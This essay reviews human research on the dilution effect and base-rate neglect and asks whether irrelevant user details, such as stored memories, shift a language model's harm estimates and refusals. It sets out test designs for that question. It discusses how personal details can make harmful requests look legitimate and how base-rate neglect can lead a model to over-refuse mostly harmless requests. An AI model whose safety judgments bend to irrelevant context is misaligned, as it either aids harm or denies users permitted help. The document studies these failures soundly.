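*Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* (Lopes, 1981) proposes that averaging comes about through a process similar to the second calculation. People compare their current judgment with the value of the next piece of evidence and move part of the way towards that value, so they need not calculate an average. Lopes pointed out that this procedure leads to a distinctive error. When weaker evidence for a conclusion follows stronger evidence for it, people become less confident in the conclusion, although they should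 become more confident.

To test this, Lopes asked students to play a machinist diagnosing milling machines. In the second of two experiments, 39 students had to decide whether a machine was one that made 75 percent of its parts too large or one that made 75 percent too small. They rated the machine after seeing ten of its parts, then revised the rating after seeing ten more. Each large part triples the odds that the machine is the first kind, and each small part cuts them to a third. A sample with six large parts and four small ones should therefore multiply the odds by nine, whatever came before it.

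Students moved their ratings in the right direction 92 percent of the time when the stronger sample came second, but only 25 percent of the time when the weaker sample did. The other experiment, in which one kind of machine worked normally, gave similar results.

The students also seemed to lose track of the original samples. When a sample of one large part and nine small ones came before a sample of eight large and two small, the average final rating was 0.59, slightly in favour of the machine that made parts too large. In the opposite order, it was 0.28. The correct probability is 10 percent in either order, because the twenty parts include two more small ones than large. Lopes suggested that once people have turned evidence into a rating, they adjust the rating without going back to the evidence.

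Lopes also describes a 1977 study in which Eils, Seaver and Edwards asked one group for their total certainty after several samples and another group for their average certainty. The odds implied by the average judgments were closer to the correct odds than those implied by the totals. People appear to be better at averaging evidence than at accumulating it, even when the task calls for accumulation.

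Averaging may be only part of what people do. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, fitted a mathematical model to the experiment with blended faces. In the model, a viewer gathers evidence in small steps, each based on the top half of the face, the bottom half or the whole face. If steps based on the strong half are right 75 percent of the time and steps based on the weak half 55 percent, switching equally between them gives 65 percent, which is worse than using the strong half alone. Combining the two by multiplying the odds gives about 79 percent. When the halves were aligned, the model fitted best with viewers using the whole face in 30 percent of steps. When the halves were shifted apart, it fitted well without any such steps. People may therefore combine evidence well when they perceive it as one object,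 and average it when they have to put the pieces together themselves.

There is also evidence that people sometimes add the weights of arguments instead of averaging them. *The paradox of argument strength*, a paper on persuasion, distinguishes the two. People who treat each argument as a separate item may add up the weights, so that a weak argument helps a strong one. This could be why mediocre articles improved the academic CV described earlier.

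*A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) is a more direct challenge. Its five experiments, on a task with objectively correct answers, reproduced the usual gap between judgments with and without nondiagnostic evidence. But participants were fairly accurate when they had both kinds of evidence, and overestimated the strength of the diagnostic evidence when they had it alone. The best-fitting explanation was that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way, for example by assuming it would agree with the evidence they can see. On this view, the useless fact corrects an error by replacing the imagined evidence.

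This explanation is also incomplete, because the extra beads in Shanteau's task made people less accurate. The two findings probably differ because the tasks were different. The averaging account also doesn't explain why anyone would give a useless fact a weight above zero, which the fact would need to have any effect.

### Assuming that a speaker is being relevant

One possible reason is that people trust the experimenter. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on shared expectations, including that speakers will say only what is relevant. A participant who reads that Robert plays tennis may reasonably assume the researchers mentioned it for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger raised this possibility, noting that a good Bayesian in that position would think the information was probably relevant. In a 1996 paper with Lerner, they returned to the question of whether dilution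 is a judgmental bias, a conversational convention "or a bit of both".

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested the idea with product judgments. Participants read positive or negative information about a product, and adding nondiagnostic information weakened the effect of both. The researchers warned half of the participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant, and dilution did not occur in that group.

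The warning could work even if the conversational account were wrong, because someone who averages out of habit might also give useless facts less weight after being told to watch for them. In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), Kemmelmeier reanalysed the data, found "only weak, if any, support" for the conversational account, and preferred one based on people's motivation. Igou defended the original conclusion in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007). Kemmelmeier replied in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007), dismissing most of the objections and citing new data and a meta-analysis as well as the reanalysis.

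Kemmelmeier also argued that dilution occurs without a cooperative speaker. Auditors, for instance, have to consider that a client may be deceiving them. The bead and face experiments raise the same difficulty, since no speaker chooses a bead that is drawn at random.

In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tried to make information seem to come from witnesses rather than the experimenter. Participants read about a death in Paris and estimated the probability that a man called Siem had assaulted the victim. Some then learned that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim. Others also learned that he took long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. When the information had no named source, the threats alone raised the average estimate by 9.3 points, and the threats with the trivia raised it by 4.8. When the information came from witnesses, the threats alone raised the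 estimate by 7.4 points, while the threats with the trivia lowered it by 1.4.

Madsen and colleagues took this as evidence against a conversational cause. But someone chose to mention the clothes and the strides in the case summary, so readers could still have wondered why. In a second study, one participant thought the prosecution would lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing substantive to say. That participant was drawing a conclusion from what the prosecution chose to present.

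That second study asked 100 people how convinced a juror would be of Siem's guilt. When a reliable witness reported threats, adding trivia from an unreliable witness lowered the average estimate from 71.6 to 63.8. When the witnesses were swapped, the trivia made no significant difference. Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution occurs only when the trivia comes from an unreliable source. However, when the unreliable witness reported the threats, belief in Siem's guilt fell below its starting point, so there was no increase for the trivia to dilute.

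The conversational account also has a gap. Suppose a listener is sure that Robert's tennis matters but thinks it equally likely to help or hurt his grades. The two possibilities cancel, so the estimate should not change. To justify a more moderate prediction, the listener must infer something else, perhaps that nobody would have mentioned tennis if the study hours settled the question. Averaging could fill this gap. People would give the tennis some weight because they expect it to be relevant, and averaging it with the study hours would pull the prediction towards the middle. "A bit of both" therefore seems the most plausible answer to the 1996 question, although no experiment described here tests the combination directly.

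### Whether these mechanisms could operate in a language model

None of these experiments shows that irrelevant details would weaken a language model's harm judgments. The arguments that they might are based on how models work, and are stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

Attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, appears similar to averaging. Each attention step takes a weighted average whose weights add up to one, so any weight on the user's love of films leaves less for the rest of the input. But a model can learn to give the films almost no weight. It also performs many attention steps and transforms the results between them, so the final judgment may not be an average of the evidence.

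Lopes's version of averaging seems less likely to apply to a model. The students appeared to adjust a rating without returning to the samples, whereas a model can still draw on the user's exact words when it decides. A model might make the students' error if it wrote down an early verdict while reasoning and then adjusted it.

Two findings bear on averaging in models, though neither tests it well. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), two older models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, gradually scored worse at detecting harmful sentences as these became a smaller part of the input. Some of this decline would occur even if the models judged each sentence exactly as before, because a detector that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless sentences raises more false alarms when there are more of them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models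 that assess whether requests and replies are safe, and found that completely irrelevant information hardly changed most of their accuracy scores. Those scores depend on the final classification, so a small fall in estimated risk might not affect them.

Similarity is a plausible explanation because models learn from examples, including examples of requests they should refuse. If few of those examples included a friendly self-description, adding one to a dangerous request could make it look less like them. Peters and Rothbart's account suggests that the effect would depend on the detail. A love of films might make the sender fit the stereotype of a bomb-maker less well, while living alone might make the sender fit it better, even if both facts were equally common among harmless senders.

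The missing-evidence explanation may also apply to models. A model given only the question about remote ignition has no information about who is asking, and might treat the sender as more sinister than the evidence warrants. An ordinary self-description could then replace that assumption and lower the model's estimate of harm, perhaps making it more accurate.

The conversational account may also apply to models, because they learn from human writing, in which people mostly mention things for a reason. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that irrelevant information sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of that time on school arithmetic problems. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, much as the warning helped Igou and Bless's participants, but neither result shows that the models or participants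 had assumed the information was relevant. That assumption would also be less reasonable for stored memories, because software, not the user, decides when to insert them.

Thinking for longer may affect models and people differently. In Tetlock and Boettger's work, people who thought in more complex ways diluted their predictions more. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) asked five models whether medical cases contained enough information to determine an answer. Without reasoning, all five tended to judge a case less determinable after the researchers added irrelevant text, even though the correct answer had not changed. Reasoning substantially reduced this tendency, but some of it remained in certain settings, including for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 when the irrelevant text doubled or quadrupled the length of the case.

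## When a worthless description displaces the base rate

In most of the dilution experiments, a useless fact led people to give less weight to useful evidence about a particular student, patient or suspect. A useless fact can also lead people to neglect the base rate (how common the outcome is), which may bias their judgment in the opposite direction.

### Lawyers and engineers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. They told 85 participants that the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 that it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer.

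One description was of Dick, a married man of 30 with no children. He had high ability and motivation, promised to do well in his field, and was popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the description to reveal nothing about his profession, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. The correct answers are therefore 30 percent for one group and 70 percent for the other. The median estimate was 50 percent in both groups.

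After the five descriptions, participants judged another man from the same 100 without any description of him. The two groups answered 30 percent and 70 percent, matching the base rates they had been given. So they remembered the base rate but ignored it when they had a worthless description.

The other descriptions did contain clues. Jack, for example, was a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of those hobbies, but the experiment doesn't require it. Both groups read the same description, so its ratio cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's:

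(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

The odds that a person is an engineer should therefore be 5.44 times as high in the group with more engineers, whatever the description. If the group with fewer engineers puts the chance that Jack is an engineer at 50 percent, the other group should put it at 84 percent. The actual estimates, averaged over the five descriptions, were 50 and 55 percent.

Kahneman and Tversky explained this with the representativeness heuristic, the shortcut that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley later used to explain dilution. People say 50 percent because Dick resembles a typical engineer about as much as he resembles a typical lawyer, and the number of engineers in the room doesn't change that.

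People may rely on a description even when they distrust it. In another of the experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read about Tom W., a tidy-minded student who liked corny puns and science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95 percent ranked computer science as more likely than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had almost three times as many students. The description came from projective personality tests, and the graduate students guessed that predictions from such tests would be right only 23 percent of the time.

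### Drawing the description from an urn

The base rate applies to Dick only if someone picked his description at random, but Kahneman and Tversky had made it up. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) suspected that telling people in writing that the selection was random was not enough to make them treat the problem as one about base rates.

They had 97 students at the University of Constance judge Jack, Dick and four real engineers and lawyers whose friends had described them. About half of the students read the original instructions. The others saw ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer, and watched the experimenter fold the sheets and shake them in an urn. They then drew one themselves. (Every sheet in an urn carried the same description, so that each student would judge all six people, but the students could not tell.)

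With written instructions, the average estimate of the chance that Dick was an engineer was 60.0 percent when 30 percent of the group were engineers and 61.2 percent when 70 percent were. With the urn, the averages were 55.6 and 73.4 percent. The urn reduced base-rate neglect but did not eliminate it, although Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote that it had vanished. A perfect judge's estimates would have differed by 40 points, not 17.8, and students with the lower base rate still overestimated Dick's chances by 26 points. Students also saw the marked sheets before each draw, so the urn may have worked partly by drawing their attention to the base rate.

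The order of the descriptions may also matter. Someone who has just read about Jack's carpentry may keep looking for revealing hobbies when Dick comes next. Among the students with written instructions, only those who judged Dick first appeared to use the base rate. Only four students in each group saw Dick first, and the statistical test was inconclusive. But an order effect would explain why Ginosar and Trope's 1980 study, which gave each participant a single description, found substantial use of base rates.

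The students' accounts of their reasoning are harder to reconcile with the results. About 42 percent of those with written instructions said they looked at the description first and used the base rate only if the description did not settle the matter. Dick's description does not settle it, so if all of these students had then relied fully on the base rate, they alone would have produced a gap of about 17 points. The whole group's gap was only 1.2 points.

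Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried a problem that their students knew from everyday life. They gave the number of games a German football team had won in a season, such as 10 out of 34, and the half-time score of one game chosen at random. The students estimated the probability that the team had won that game. When the score was level at half-time, the median estimate matched the team's base rate exactly in three out of four cases. The students apparently regarded a draw as uninformative and, unlike the people judging Dick, did not let it displace the base rate. (They were wrong about the draw. In the 1985/86 season, it had a likelihood ratio of about 0.72, which makes a win somewhat less likely.)

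### Who wrote the description

The original instructions stated that psychologists had written the descriptions and that experts did very well at the task, which could have encouraged participants to concentrate on personality. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues argued in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (1987; published in a journal in 1991) that participants took these statements as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Their argument resembles the conversational explanation of dilution.

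In their first experiment, 44 German students read a description like Jack's and knew that 30 percent of the group were engineers. The researchers varied the supposed source of the description and whether the instructions presented the task as a psychology problem or a statistics problem. The table gives the average estimates.

| | A person wrote the description | A computer picked the sentences at random |
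|---|---|---|
| Psychology task | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics task | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology version, attributing the same sentences to a computer nearly halved the estimate. In the statistics version, it raised the estimate. Schwarz and colleagues explained this increase by people's respect for random samples in statistics. They had not made a clear prediction for that version, and each figure comes from 11 people, so the psychology result is more convincing.

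A second experiment, with 48 American students, tested whether people rely on whatever the experimenter varies. At a base rate of 30 percent, students who judged both Dick and Jack put Jack at 73 percent, those who judged only Jack put him at 62 percent, and those who judged Jack against two different base rates put him at 51 percent. However, varying the base rate made little difference in the football problem, so people may not always rely on what is varied.

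These experiments show that the source and setting of a description affect how much weight people give it. They don't show that people can ignore a worthless description, because Jack's hobbies are genuine clues. The main comparisons also all used a 30 percent base rate, so they can't show whether people gave the base rate more weight or the description less.

### How much of the base rate people use

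A modified form of Bayes' rule makes that separation possible. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes a form from 1980, due to Grether, with one exponent on the evidence and another on the base rate:

odds after the evidence = (likelihood ratio)ᵃ × (base-rate odds)ᵇ

A perfect judge has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. If *b* is 0, the base rate has no effect. When two groups read the same description with different base rates, the evidence term cancels as before, and we can estimate *b* from their answers. The table gives these estimates for the experiments above and a recent replication. They are approximate because they come from group averages or medians.

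| Experiment | Estimate with 30% engineers | Estimate with 70% engineers | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, no description | 30 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Kahneman and Tversky, Dick | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Kahneman and Tversky, five descriptions | 50 | 55 | 0.12 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, Dick, written instructions | 60.0 | 61.2 | 0.03 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, Dick, urn | 55.6 | 73.4 | 0.47 |
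| Gigerenzer and colleagues, Jack, written instructions | 71.4 | 81.3 | 0.33 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, Jack, urn | 64.4 | 79.5 | 0.45 |
| 2025 replication, Jack | 52.2 | 68.0 | 0.39 |
| 2025 replication, Jack, repeated weeks later | 52.4 | 70.7 | 0.46 |

The replication comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans and repeated many classic experiments. Nearly all the others came out as expected, but the lawyer and engineer problem did not, because participants' estimates clearly depended on the base rate. Participants still adjusted for it much less than they should have. One group's estimate was 52 percent, so the other's should have been about 86 percent, but it was 68.

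This supports Koehler's argument in his review *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996) that people almost always use base rates, and that how much they use them depends on the task. According to Koehler, people give base rates more weight when they learn them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the description.

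The Dick description is the extreme case of a description less informative than the base rate, yet the table shows both total neglect and moderate use of the base rate. Toubia and colleagues gave participants only the Jack description, so their large sample does not resolve this discrepancy. It seems safe to say that a worthless description *can* displace the base rate entirely, but not that it usually does.

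### Why dilution and base-rate neglect can point in opposite directions

A useless fact reduces the weight of the diagnostic evidence (*a*) in dilution and the weight of the base rate (*b*) in base-rate neglect.

Suppose that 2 percent of people who send a certain type of request mean harm, so the odds of harm are 1 to 49, and that nothing in the wording distinguishes them from the rest. The assistant then reads that the user is a project coordinator who likes films, a description equally common among harmful and harmless senders. The correct estimate is still 2 percent. Dilution of diagnostic evidence cannot change the assistant's estimate, because there is no such evidence to dilute. But if the profile halves the weight the assistant gives the base rate, the odds become the square root of 1/49, or 1 to 7, and the estimate rises to 12.5 percent. If the profile displaces the base rate completely,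 as Dick's description did, the estimate is 50 percent.

A friendly, irrelevant profile would then *raise* the model's estimate of the probability of harm. If the model refused whenever that estimate exceeded 10 percent, even the smaller error would make it refuse all such requests, 98 percent of which are harmless.

The table gives results for other invented cases. In each one, the useless fact halves either *a* or *b* and leaves the other at 1. The likelihood ratio of 16 was used earlier for the suspicious wording of the ignition request, and a ratio of 1/16 could represent equally strong evidence of innocence.

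| Base rate of harm | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Correct estimate | With dilution | With base-rate neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 16 | 25% | 8% | 70% |
| 20% | 16 | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 1/16 | 1.5% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 16 | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |

Dilution and base-rate neglect can each make a judge more lenient or more suspicious. Dilution lowers the estimated probability of harm when the evidence suggests harm and raises it when the evidence suggests innocence. Base-rate neglect raises the estimate when harm is rare and lowers it when harm is common. Harm is probably rare for most types of request that an assistant receives, so neglect would usually cause unnecessary suspicion. The two errors can also offset each other, so an unchanged estimate would not prove that a profile had no influence.

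The classic dilution experiments could not distinguish between these errors. In Shanteau's bead task, the base rate was 50 percent, so neglecting it made no difference. In Tetlock and Boettger's grades task, the neutral answer of 3.0 was roughly the average grade, so predictions that moved towards the middle of the scale also moved towards the base rate.

A single process could cause both errors. Suppose a judge averages, as in the previous section, and has an initial impression of 2 percent with a weight of 1. A useless profile with a value of 50 percent and a weight of 0.5 raises the judgment to (0.02 + 0.25) ÷ 1.5, or 18 percent. The same profile would lower a judgment that started at 80 percent. Averaging pulls every estimate towards the value the judge gives the useless fact, whether the estimate came from evidence or a base rate.

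Outside experiments, nobody tells an assistant that 2 percent of senders mean harm. Koehler objected that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, so it can be unfair to compare people with a mechanical application of Bayes' rule. The share of harmful senders could differ between a chemistry tutoring service and a general chatbot, and it could change when a dangerous trick spreads online. A model that departs from an experimenter's 2 percent may be using a different base rate.

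### Base rates in language models

Early results suggested that models neglected base rates as people do. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 made this error about as often as people do. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, collected 420 responses each from two somewhat newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. They then read that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had recently performed surgery, and estimated the probability again. They also estimated what share of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used each model's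 own estimates to calculate what its final answer should have been.

Both models came close to the calculated answers, as people had in an earlier study. But this is a weak test of base-rate neglect, because a model that ignored the base rate would also have passed. In at least 99 percent of trials, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. If none do, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the correct answer is 100 percent whatever the base rate.

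The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final estimates were 100 percent, but the median final estimate was 95 percent when it gave those figures last.

Vitali and Banaji then asked the models to assess a person who had reasoned from the same base rates. The models condemned that person more strongly than human participants had. A model might therefore have learned a base rate but treat using it as objectionable, at least when it concerns men and women. This could matter if a harm judgment depended on the user's social group, but probably less if it depended only on how often a type of request is harmful.

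Toubia and colleagues used the original lawyer and engineer problem. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each participant's answers to other parts of the survey and had it predict how that person would respond. Neither the human participants nor the simulated ones showed the classic neglect of base rates. However, the model was imitating people who had used the base rate, so its answers are weak evidence of how it would judge the problem itself.

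*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the Linda problem under the misleading heading "Base rate neglect". The question does not state a base rate. It describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. It tests whether a model understands that the second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many textbooks discuss the problem, so a model could answer correctly from memory.

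None of these experiments gave a model a stated base rate and a worthless description, then asked for its own judgment, so it is unclear whether an irrelevant user profile would displace a model's base rate for harm. Even if it did, the estimate might not move towards 50 percent. A model might stay at 2 percent after reading the profile, or jump to 90 percent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models asked directly for a single probability tend to answer near the ends of the scale, and that reasoning models rarely give values near the middle.

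## How to recognise dilution in a model's safety decisions

The expectation that personal details will weaken a model's harm judgments comes from an analogy with people. The argument runs as follows:

1. People make weaker judgments when they receive nondiagnostic details along with diagnostic ones.
2. Language models pick up this tendency from human writing, or combine evidence in a similar way.
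3. The details that assistants hold about their users are nondiagnostic for harm.
4. Models that receive such details will therefore underestimate the harm from dangerous requests.

### Whether the analogy holds

Irrelevant details dilute some human judgments but not others. Highhouse and colleagues found no dilution in grade predictions, but *The Moral Dilution Effect* found it in judgments of bad actors, which are closer to harm judgments. The human evidence therefore supports predicting, at most, that some details will weaken some harm judgments.

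A model may reproduce a famous psychology finding only when it recognises the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran five classic experiments on open-weight models and found that they did not consistently show the human biases, which counts against the view that models absorb such biases from text. In Asch's conformity experiment, people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third go along with it. Three models almost never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but one of them, gpt-oss-120B, followed it in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. The same model showed no sunk-cost effect, the human tendency to continue a failing project because of what people have already put into it. A dilution test that reused the example of Robert and his tennis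 would therefore be hard to interpret, because a model might recognise it.

Whether models combine evidence as people do seems to depend on the model. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six yes-or-no reports from two sources, and told them how reliable each report was and how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could reason before answering, weighted the evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. GPT-6 Luna, without reasoning, gave the evidence only about 28 percent of its correct weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the evidence too much weight. When a source's second and third reports could only repeat its first, and so added no information, Haiku still gave the three reports nearly three times the weight of one, which made its judgments stronger. However, the prompts contained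 every number needed to calculate the answer, and real requests do not.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested something closer to dilution on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models answered science, trivia and arithmetic questions either with no supporting text or with a passage meant for a different question. The irrelevant passage lowered their stated confidence in five of the six comparisons, for example from 92.5 to 86.1 percent for GPT-4o on science. But accuracy fell in all six, so some of the lost confidence may have been justified.

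Everyday details such as a love of films are plausibly nondiagnostic for most dangerous requests. But in the human experiments, the useless facts described the person or thing that participants were judging. For example, participants were told about Robert's tennis when they made a prediction about Robert. An assistant's stored facts describe the requester, while the harm may lie in the request. The model is partly judging a person when it gets the ignition question, but it is judging only a text when it gets a request for nerve agent instructions. A closer human parallel would be to tell people about someone's hobbies and then ask them to rate the danger of the instructions that person wants. None of the human experiments described earlier did this.

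This mismatch suggests a way to test the explanations of dilution against each other. If personal details weaken a harm judgment by making the sender seem less like a typical wrongdoer, they should affect the ignition question but hardly affect the nerve agent one. If the model averages everything in its input, the details should weaken both judgments.

Even if all the premises were true, models would not necessarily underestimate harm. If a model overestimates the harm of an alarming request presented alone, as the participants in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* overrated diagnostic evidence, a lower estimate would be more accurate. Dilution should also make harmless requests seem more harmful, which makes it possible to recognise.

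### Multiplying or adding

Dilution and a shift in caution can lower the rating of a harmful request by the same amount. The difference is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, 50 percent is 0, 80 percent is +1.39 and 20 percent is −1.39. In the simplest case, dilution multiplies the log-odds by a factor below 1, while a shift in caution adds a constant. The table uses a factor of 0.75 and a constant of −0.35.

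| Estimate without details | With dilution | With a shift in caution |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 20% | 26% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 4% |

Dilution and a shift in caution both lower a harm estimate of 80 percent to 74. In practice, you can tell them apart only on harmless requests, where dilution raises an estimate of 20 percent and a shift in caution lowers it.

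Both can also occur together, so it is better to estimate them at the same time:

log-odds with details = *k* × log-odds without details + *c*

Researchers use an equation of this form to describe how people distort probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) calls it the linear-in-log-odds model. In a model's harm judgments, a *k* below 1 suggests dilution, and a *c* other than 0 suggests a shift in caution.

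The base rate complicates this interpretation. Dilution weakens only the evidence, so it pulls estimates towards the base rate, which is not necessarily 50 percent. Suppose the base rate of harm is 20 percent and irrelevant details reduce the weight of the evidence to 0.75. An estimate of 80 percent falls to 67 percent, one of 20 percent stays the same, and one of 5 percent rises to 7 percent. Fitting the equation gives a *k* of 0.75 and a *c* of −0.35, even though the model's general level of caution has not changed. An experimenter whose harmless requests all started near 20 percent would see no rise and might wrongly rule out dilution.

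Base-rate neglect can look like either dilution or a shift towards more caution. If irrelevant details reduce the weight of a 20 percent base rate to 0.75, they add 0.35 to the log-odds of harm for every request, as a shift towards more caution would. If the harmful requests are of a type where harm is common and the harmless ones are of a type where it is rare, neglect moves the model's estimates for both groups towards 50 percent, as dilution would. To tell neglect from these other errors, an experimenter has to state the base rate and vary it while keeping the request the same.

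### What each explanation predicts

Intent legitimation and random instability are the other main alternative explanations to dilution. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, introduced the term intent legitimation for cases where harmless memories make a harmful request look justified. For instance, a model that remembers a user's hiking trips may treat a dangerous request as an innocent question about campfires. Random instability means that any change to the input can change the answer, in no consistent direction.

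| Explanation | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | More details | Details that match the request's topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Seem less harmful | Seem more harmful | Larger effect, but each detail adds less | No special effect |
| Shift in caution | All move in one direction | Move in the same direction | Effect need not grow | No special effect |
| Intent legitimation | Seem less harmful | Little change | Larger effect only if a new detail matches | Needed for the effect |
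| Base-rate neglect | Seem more harmful if harm is rare for that type of request, less if it is common | Same as for harmful requests of that type | One description may be enough | No special effect |
| Random instability | Move up or down | Move up or down | Ratings may scatter more | No special effect |

The predictions for dilution assume averaging. On Peters and Rothbart's account, some details could strengthen the judgment instead.

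Details that match the topic of a request need care because they are the most likely to be diagnostic. A firework licence, for example, is diagnostic for the ignition question. Requests that are dangerous no matter who sends them give clearer evidence of intent legitimation.

A model's responses can vary considerably with added text that contains nothing new. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) added either repeated findings or irrelevant text to medical cases. The models' next responses differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons.

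Random changes can also look like dilution. Suppose an experimenter selects harmful requests that a model refused once and harmless ones that it answered once. On a second attempt, the model will probably answer a few of the harmful requests and refuse a few of the harmless ones, even without any added details. Similarly, if a model picks a random number from 0 to 100 in one trial out of ten, an average rating of 80 will become 77 and an average of 20 will become 23. Repeating the trials without the added details shows how much of the change is due to chance.

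### Why refusals reveal dilution only near the threshold

Dilution turns a refusal into an answer only if it lowers the model's estimate of harm below its threshold for refusing. If the threshold is 70 percent and dilution multiplies the log-odds of harm by 0.75, the model answers requests that it would otherwise have rated between 70 and 76 percent. The estimate for a blatant request falls from 99 to 97 percent and the model still refuses, so a test using only blatant requests would miss the dilution.

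Whether dilution makes a model stricter or more lenient depends on its refusal threshold. A model that refuses above 30 percent would become stricter, because it would start refusing requests it had rated between 24 and 30 percent. With a threshold of exactly 50 percent, no decision would change. In each case, dilution has the same effect on refusals as moving the threshold. If a model always acted on its estimates in the same way, it would be impossible to tell dilution from a shift in caution by looking only at refusals, even with harmless requests included.

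Randomness in a model's decisions makes dilution easier to distinguish from a shift. For example, a model might rate harmful requests as 80 percent likely to be harmful and harmless ones as 20 percent likely, and refuse anything above 50 percent. If each decision also includes random variation with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the model refuses 92 percent of harmful requests and 8 percent of harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests fall to 85 percent if dilution multiplies the log-odds by 0.75 or if a shift lowers them by 0.35. Refusals of harmless requests rise to 15 percent with dilution but fall to 4 percent with the shift.

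Signal detection theory summarises such patterns with two numbers. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and the criterion measures reluctance to refuse. In the example, dilution lowers sensitivity from 2.8 to 2.1 and leaves the criterion at 0. The shift in caution raises the criterion from 0 to 0.35 and leaves sensitivity unchanged.

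Text that accompanies a request often changes the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes. The type of prompt affected the criterion much more than it affected sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. However, these prompts told the models what to do, unlike an irrelevant personal detail such as a user's love of films.

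An input with no content can have a similar effect. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 22 model settings, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two settings. The image made 10 settings clearly stricter and 7 clearly looser. In 14 settings, refusals clearly rose for both sets of requests or clearly fell for both.

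Two of the models illustrate why the harmless requests matter.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.75 |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by about half in both models, so the difference between them appears only when harmless requests are included. LLaVA became more permissive in general, while Pixtral became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Pixtral's result is closer to what dilution predicts, but other kinds of confusion could also cause it. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the image changed any model's judgment of harm.

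### What a decisive test needs

The details should first pass a pretest like the one Tetlock and Boettger used. An experimenter can also ask the model how common each detail is among harmful and harmless senders, much as Vitali and Banaji asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. If the model gives different figures for the two groups, the detail should change its rating, and that change is not dilution. The test should use many details, because a single hobby may fit a stereotype or clash with one.

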